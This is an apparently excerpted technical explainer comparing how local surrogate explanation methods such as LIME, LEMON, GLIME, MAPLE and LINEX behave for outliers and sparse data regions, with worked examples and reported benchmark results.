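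For an isolated instance, data can be too scarce even with few features. With two independent, normally distributed features, only about one data point in a million lies within half a standard deviation of an instance 5 standard deviations from the mean, so an auditor would need over 20 million people to expect 20 in that region. Because λ depends on the instance with the smallest region, a single outlier can also make the guarantee for the whole audit useless. If the auditor leaves outliers out, the audit doesn't cover them. Including them might not help either, because if one person in a thousand is an outlier and all the outliers' explanations are wrong, the share of bad explanations rises by only 0.001, well within a tolerance of 0.01.

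Query access removes this obstacle, because the auditor can create points near the instance instead of waiting for them to occur. With 1,000 random queries in a chosen region, the auditor can estimate how often the surrogate and the model disagree. The estimate has a 95% probability of being within about 0.04 of the true rate, for any number of features. But it applies only to the kind of points the auditor generates, and an outlier has too few real neighbours to show which of those points are realistic.

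The auditor also has to query the same model that makes the decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes an attack in which a provider uses a biased model for real inputs and an unbiased one for inputs that a classifier labels as artificial. Queries around an outlier are especially vulnerable to this attack because they look artificial even when the outlier is a real person.

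## Do other ways of sampling work better in sparse regions?

LIME's own sampling options either leave an outlier without neighbours or surround it with points in a region where f had little training data. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but the published results are mostly averages over ordinary test instances, so one usually has to work through a method's algorithm to learn how it treats an outlier.

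Two earlier outliers make useful test cases, because f is flat around both and the correct local slope is zero:

- **The applicant with an income of 150.** Reference incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in thousands. The model ignores debt and returns 0.3 for incomes below 75, 0.9 from 75 to 120, and 0.1 above 120.
- **The instance on a plateau.** The model uses one of two features. Its output rises from 0 to 1 over the first 3 standard deviations above the mean and then stays at 1. The instance is at 5.

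### Sampling close to the instance

LEMON, a variant of LIME, samples each point by drawing a random direction and then a distance, with probabilities that match the kernel. All its points therefore have the same weight, and few land far from the instance being explained. In tests with three datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths, its surrogates had about half the error of LIME's on average. The test points came from the kind of neighbourhood that LEMON samples, which favours it, though a local explanation is supposed to be accurate there.

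LEMON samples as many points near an outlier as near any other instance. With a narrow kernel, it would correctly report a slope of zero for both test cases. But the applicant would not learn from this that the model returns 0.9 for incomes just below 120.

LIME's default width is a poor choice for LEMON. With ten features, the sampled points have a standard deviation in each feature about 2.4 times that of the reference data, compared with 0.92 times for the weighted points in LIME's instance-centred sampling. The LEMON paper also reports that for some outliers nearly all the sampled points had the same output, which made R² meaningless.

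### Sampling at the decision boundary

If f is a classifier, the surrogate can instead approximate f near the boundary where the predicted class changes. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* presents a method called Local Surrogate, which generates points in growing spheres around the instance until one gets a different class. It then samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate there. This is meant to stop features that matter across the whole dataset from hiding those that matter at the nearest boundary.

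The researchers tested it on random forests with 200 trees. They measured the surrogate's AUC in a small sphere around each test instance. AUC is the probability that the surrogate gives a random point of one class a higher score than a random point of the other.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a tuned kernel width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
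| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These averages cover whole test sets and do not separate outliers from other instances. The radius of the sphere was 5% of the distance to the farthest row, so an outlier's sphere was larger than an ordinary instance's. AUC is also undefined if every point in the sphere has the same class, which can easily happen far from a boundary.

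For the applicant with an income of 150, the search would stop just below 120. The surrogate would then give income a negative coefficient and debt a coefficient of about zero, which correctly describes the nearest change in the decision. The size of the income coefficient means little, because the output jumps at 120, so halving the radius of the ball would double it.

Boundary sampling would also show that income decides the prediction for the earlier applicant, who is 7 standard deviations above the mean. The local slope there is zero because the model's only threshold is at 3.

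The nearest boundary may lie where there are no data. Suppose f adds two independent standard normal features and the class changes where the sum is zero. For an instance at (7, 0), the nearest boundary point is (3.5, −3.5), almost 5 standard deviations from the mean. Among 5,000 reference rows, the expected number at least that far from the mean is 0.02. The surrogate gets the direction right because f is linear, but a neural network's boundary could have almost any shape where there are no data.

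#### Bracketing the boundary

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) locates the boundary with adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. It creates 150 points within 0.2 of the instance, measured on standardised features, then pushes each point across the boundary with one attack and back again with a second. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. ABLE fits a logistic regression to all 150 pairs and uses it as the surrogate.

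The evaluation of ABLE used three types of neural network and six datasets, with 100 random test instances from each dataset. Stability here means the overlap between the five most important features before and after a small change to the instance.

| Method | Average R² | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with a gradient-based attack (PGD) | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with an attack that uses only outputs | 0.831 | 0.901 |
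| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Three of ABLE's four versions need the model's gradients, so only the version in the second row is a direct substitute for LIME. It had a higher R² than LIME in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

The R² scores are not strictly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method in its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood was very small, and a straight line usually fits a small region better. ABLE's R² did fall as they enlarged the radius, but only from 0.908 at 0.2 to 0.890 at 1.0, averaged over the four versions.

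ABLE has the same weakness as Local Surrogate for outliers. All its attacks start close to the instance, so the pairs cover only a small part of the boundary, and that part may be far from any data.

### Building the weights into the sampling

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace much of LIME's instability on images to tiny sample weights. In their formula, a copy of the image that lacks k patches has weight e^(−k/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, a copy lacking one patch has weight e^−16, about one ten-millionth. The factor 2 in LIME's code would make this e^−8, or about 0.0003. For an image with 20 patches, only about one random copy in 50,000 lacks fewer than two patches.

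The weighted errors are so small that the ridge penalty dominates and the coefficients shrink towards zero. In one example, the sets of most important patches from two runs had a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because the fit then depended on very few usable copies.

The same mechanism shrinks the coefficients of a distant outlier under mean-centred sampling. For images, the effect depends on the distance metric. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, but the weights stay much larger under LIME's default cosine distance, so users who keep the default should not see this collapse.

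GLIME's solution is to draw points from a distribution that already includes the weights:

P̃(z) = π(z) · P(z) / Z,

where P is LIME's sampling distribution, π the weight and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every point then counts equally. For images, this means keeping each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)). With unlimited samples, the result is the same as LIME's, but it needs far fewer samples to get close.

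Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs. At a width of 0.25, with 1,024 samples, the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was 0.998. This score may be trivial, because at that width the formula blanks a patch with a probability of about one in nine million. In 1,024 copies of an image with 50 patches, the expected number of blanked patches is 0.006, so in nearly every run all the copies would be unaltered. At a width of 0.5, where blanked patches do occur, the index was 0.772. Another version of GLIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the instance, scored about 0.91 at every width.

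In a small test, ten people rated how well the explanations helped them understand wrong predictions. GLIME averaged 3.42 out of 5 and LIME 2.33.

The experiments covered images and film reviews, but the effect of the same change on tabular data is easy to calculate. When the model was the sum of two features and the instance was 7 standard deviations from the mean, mean-centred sampling gave coefficients of 0.27 and 0.01. Building the weights into the sampling gives all 5,000 points full weight, so the penalty becomes negligible and both coefficients equal the correct value of 1.00.

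The sampled points are still in the wrong place. For the instance on the plateau, their centre remains 2.35 standard deviations from the mean. The explanation becomes more repeatable but less accurate. The coefficient rises from LIME's +0.15 to +0.27, although the correct slope is zero. LIME's coefficient was closer only because the instance's own row and the penalty flattened the line. Adding noise around the instance, as LEMON does, would fix the location.

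### Choosing the kernel width

OptiLIME, the method of Visani and colleagues, keeps LIME's sampling and searches for the widest kernel that reaches a chosen R². They applied it to a model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 clinical features. With a target R² of 0.9, the explanations for two randomly chosen people took 123 and 147 seconds. An extra year of age raised the risk score by 3.56 for one, aged 65, and by 0.79 for the other, aged 49. The 49-year-old's explanation needed a narrower kernel and was less stable. Visani and colleagues suggest that the model is probably less linear around that person.

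OptiLIME also removes the ridge penalty, which helps with outliers. Without the penalty, even LIME's few usable points would give the correct slopes for the sum of two features.

On the plateau, however, the R² target makes OptiLIME choose a kernel that centres the weighted points away from the instance. With mean-centred sampling and unlimited points, the widest kernel with an R² of 0.9 has a width of about 2.6. This centres the weighted points only 0.65 standard deviations from the mean and gives a slope of +0.25. A width of 0.5 would give a slope of about 0.004, very close to the correct value of zero, but an R² of only about 0.06. The R² is so low because the model's output is nearly constant there, which leaves hardly any variation for the surrogate to reproduce, so OptiLIME would reject the better explanation.

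#### Making narrow kernels usable

*s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) examines why LIME can fail as the kernel narrows. Its method is unrelated to S-LIME, which tests the order in which LIME selects features. On a wine dataset with binning off and a kernel width of 0.1, LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero for one instance, because nearly all the weight was on the instance itself.

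For tabular data, s-LIME adds noise with standard deviation σ to the instance and gives every point equal weight. As σ shrinks, the points move closer to the instance but keep their equal weights, and the coefficients approach the gradient of f. For images, s-LIME fades patches towards black instead of blanking them. It cannot handle text, because a word is either present or absent.

The benefit depends on the type of model. Gaudel and colleagues chose the width with the best average R² for each method:

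| Model and dataset | s-LIME, R² | LIME, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Neural network, COMPAS | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Random forest, diabetes | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forest's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and s-LIME returns zeros if σ is too small. This is a particular problem for outliers. If a forest's outermost possible split is 3.7 standard deviations from the mean and the instance is at 7, the noise has to move a point by 3.3 to reach that split. With σ = 1, only two or three of 5,000 points would get that far.

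One width will not suit every instance either. For a deep network that classifies time series, the best widths for three instances were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A width chosen for the best average will mostly reflect what works for ordinary instances.

### Using only real data

Using real rows avoids impossible combinations of features. *DLIME* (2019) divides the training data into clusters in advance by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. To explain an instance, it finds the nearest training rows, picks the cluster most of them belong to, and fits a linear regression to that whole cluster.

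Repeated runs of DLIME always agree, but Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be poor, and it is poor in both kinds of sparse region. For the applicant with an income of 150, the nearest rows have incomes just below 100. If the clustering has split the data into a lower and an upper half, DLIME fits its line to incomes from 50 to 100, where the output rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The coefficient is +0.52 per standard deviation, which wrongly suggests that a lower income would hurt this applicant.

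In the firm with apprentices and older employees, a 40-year-old is closer to the apprentices and gets their explanation, while a 42-year-old gets the older group's. LIME's default bins have the same effect.

A single extreme row can distort the clusters. If a column holds 1,000 values from 0 to 100 and one value of 10,000, splitting the data into two clusters will usually put the extreme value in one and everything else in the other, so all ordinary instances get the same explanation.

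#### Neighbours chosen by a forest

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces MAPLE, which chooses neighbours according to how the model behaves. MAPLE trains a random forest on the black-box model's outputs. In each tree, the training rows that share a leaf with the instance divide one unit of weight equally, and MAPLE averages these weights over the trees. It then fits a weighted linear regression, using the features that were most useful for the first split in each tree.

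MAPLE's weights always add up to 1, so an outlier always has neighbours, but these are the rows in the outermost leaves, however far they are from the instance. For the applicant with an income of 150, the forest would split at 75 and use the incomes from 75 to 100, where the output is always 0.9. MAPLE would report a slope of zero, which happens to be correct, and an output of 0.9, which is wrong by 0.8. It avoids DLIME's wrong sign because its neighbourhood stops where the output changes.

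Plotting MAPLE's weighted rows can also show that an explanation comes from data away from the instance. Plumb and colleagues suggest plotting the rows along each feature and checking whether they are centred on the instance. They interpret an off-centre plot as evidence of a nearby jump in the output, but an outlier would also produce one because all its neighbours lie on the same side.

### Generating realistic points

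Some methods learn what realistic data look like and use this to create or weight the sampled points, which can prevent impossible combinations of features. Whether this helps with outliers depends on what the method can learn about a region with no training data.

ALIME trains an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. It weights each sampled point by exp(−D), where D is the distance between the point's code and the instance's. In Tan and colleagues' image experiments, ALIME was more stable than LIME, with a Jaccard index of 0.688 at a width of 0.5. They warn that ALIME's weights can also become very small if the points are far from the instance. If the instance is an outlier, the auto-encoder was not trained on similar inputs, so its codes there are extrapolations and the distances between them may be a poor measure of similarity.

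*MeLIME* (2020) draws its points from a generator of realistic data. One option is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training row. Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MeLIME with LIME in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2023). On iris flowers, the surrogate's output at the instance differed from the model's by an average of 0.008 for MeLIME and 0.015 for LIME. On pictures of clothes, the average difference was 0.001 for MeLIME and 0.162 for LIME.

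Kernel density estimation may produce almost no samples near an outlier. With 5,000 rows and two independent, standard normal features, a common rule gives the bell curve around each row a standard deviation of 0.24. For an instance 5 standard deviations from the mean, the chance that even one of 5,000 draws lands within half a standard deviation of it is below 1%. A generator restricted to the instance's surroundings would have to produce slightly altered copies of the nearest rows, however far away they are.

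CALIME instead infers causal relationships between features from reference data and generates points that respect them. For example, if it learns that spending is about 80% of income, it can create neighbours for an applicant with fifty times the median income, each spending about 80% of their income. These neighbours look consistent, but very rich people may well spend a much smaller share, and the reference data contain no evidence either way.

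The tests by Khadka and colleagues show that sampling realistic points does not guarantee good explanations. CALIME had a higher average R² than LIME but by far the lowest stability, and it took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation.

### Requiring neighbourhoods to agree

Dhurandhar and colleagues use the sampled points more cautiously. Their method, LINEX, resamples one neighbourhood into two versions and finds coefficients that suit both. It gives each version its own set of coefficients and adjusts the two sets in turn, within a fixed limit, so that each fits what the other leaves unexplained. When neither set changes any more, it adds them together to get the final coefficients.

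When features are independent, LINEX provably sets a feature's coefficient to zero if separate fits would give it opposite signs. If the signs agree, LINEX keeps the coefficient closer to zero. For example, 0.30 and 0.12 become 0.12, while 0.19 and −0.22 become 0.

On iris data, the average difference between the coefficients of neighbouring instances fell from 0.319 for LIME to 0.044 for LINEX. Just averaging LIME's explanations over the two versions lowered it to 0.143. Across all datasets and measures, LINEX did significantly better than the other methods in 21 of 40 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Experts at a financial institution tried LINEX on a fraud model and judged the explanations sensible, especially their signs, in 913 of 1,000 cases.

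For an outlier, sampling noise would make LINEX's coefficients smaller. If two independent estimates each vary around a true value of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20, LINEX would return about 0.20 on average. This caution is reasonable for someone seeking advice on what to change, but it makes a feature look less important for an outlier than for an ordinary instance, even if f responds to it equally in both places. A coefficient of zero can mean either that the feature has no effect or that the two fits disagreed.

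Requiring two versions of a neighbourhood to agree does not correct the explanation if both are in the wrong place. For example, if LINEX used LIME's default bins for the applicant with an income of 150, both versions would give about +0.60, and so would LINEX.

#### Explaining a whole region

Amoukou and Brunel avoid artificial points. Their method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each row in a dataset becomes when the model is trained without a given feature. It groups rows with similar results and gives each instance the average importance scores of its group. The scores have no sign, so they show which features matter but not whether those features raise or lower the prediction.

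They tested it on three formulas in which different features matter in different regions. The table shows the share of the truly important features that each method ranked at the top, over 50 runs.

| Formula | R-LOCO | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in each region | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Curved in each region | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| With interactions | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The groups have to match the model's real regions. When Amoukou and Brunel supplied the correct groups, the scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. They also describe a model that R-LOCO cannot divide properly. That model returns the second feature when the first is positive and minus the second when the first is negative. The errors are the same size in both regions, so the groups mix the two regions.

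A new outlier gets the explanation of an existing group, however little it resembles the members. The published rule for choosing the group makes this worse because it adds up the distances to all members, which favors small groups. Suppose an outlier is on average 60 units from a group of 100 rows and 50 units from a group of 900. The sums are 6,000 and 45,000, so the outlier joins the smaller, more distant group. Using average distances would put it in the closer one.

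### Nearby points or realistic points

Sampled points can be both nearby and realistic when the instance is ordinary, but usually only one or the other when it is an outlier. The table gives typical distances for 5,000 real rows with two independent, normally distributed features.

| Distance of the instance from the mean | Distance to the nearest row | Distance that covers the nearest 100 rows |
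|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

*All distances in standard deviations.*

For an instance 7 standard deviations from the mean, the nearest real row is about halfway back to the mean. A method that uses 100 real rows must include some only 2 standard deviations from the mean. More data helps little, since even with five million rows the nearest would still be about 2 standard deviations from the instance. Points sampled closer to the instance than the nearest real row show how f extrapolates.

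Better sampling can still make the nearby points less unusual. Suppose income and spending have a correlation of 0.95 and an applicant is 5 standard deviations above average in both. The applicant's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 25.6. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature raises the average squared distance of the sampled points to 30.8, because it often separates income from spending. Noise with the same correlation as the data raises it only to 26.1. But 99% of real applicants are below 9.2, so even these points lie far outside the data.
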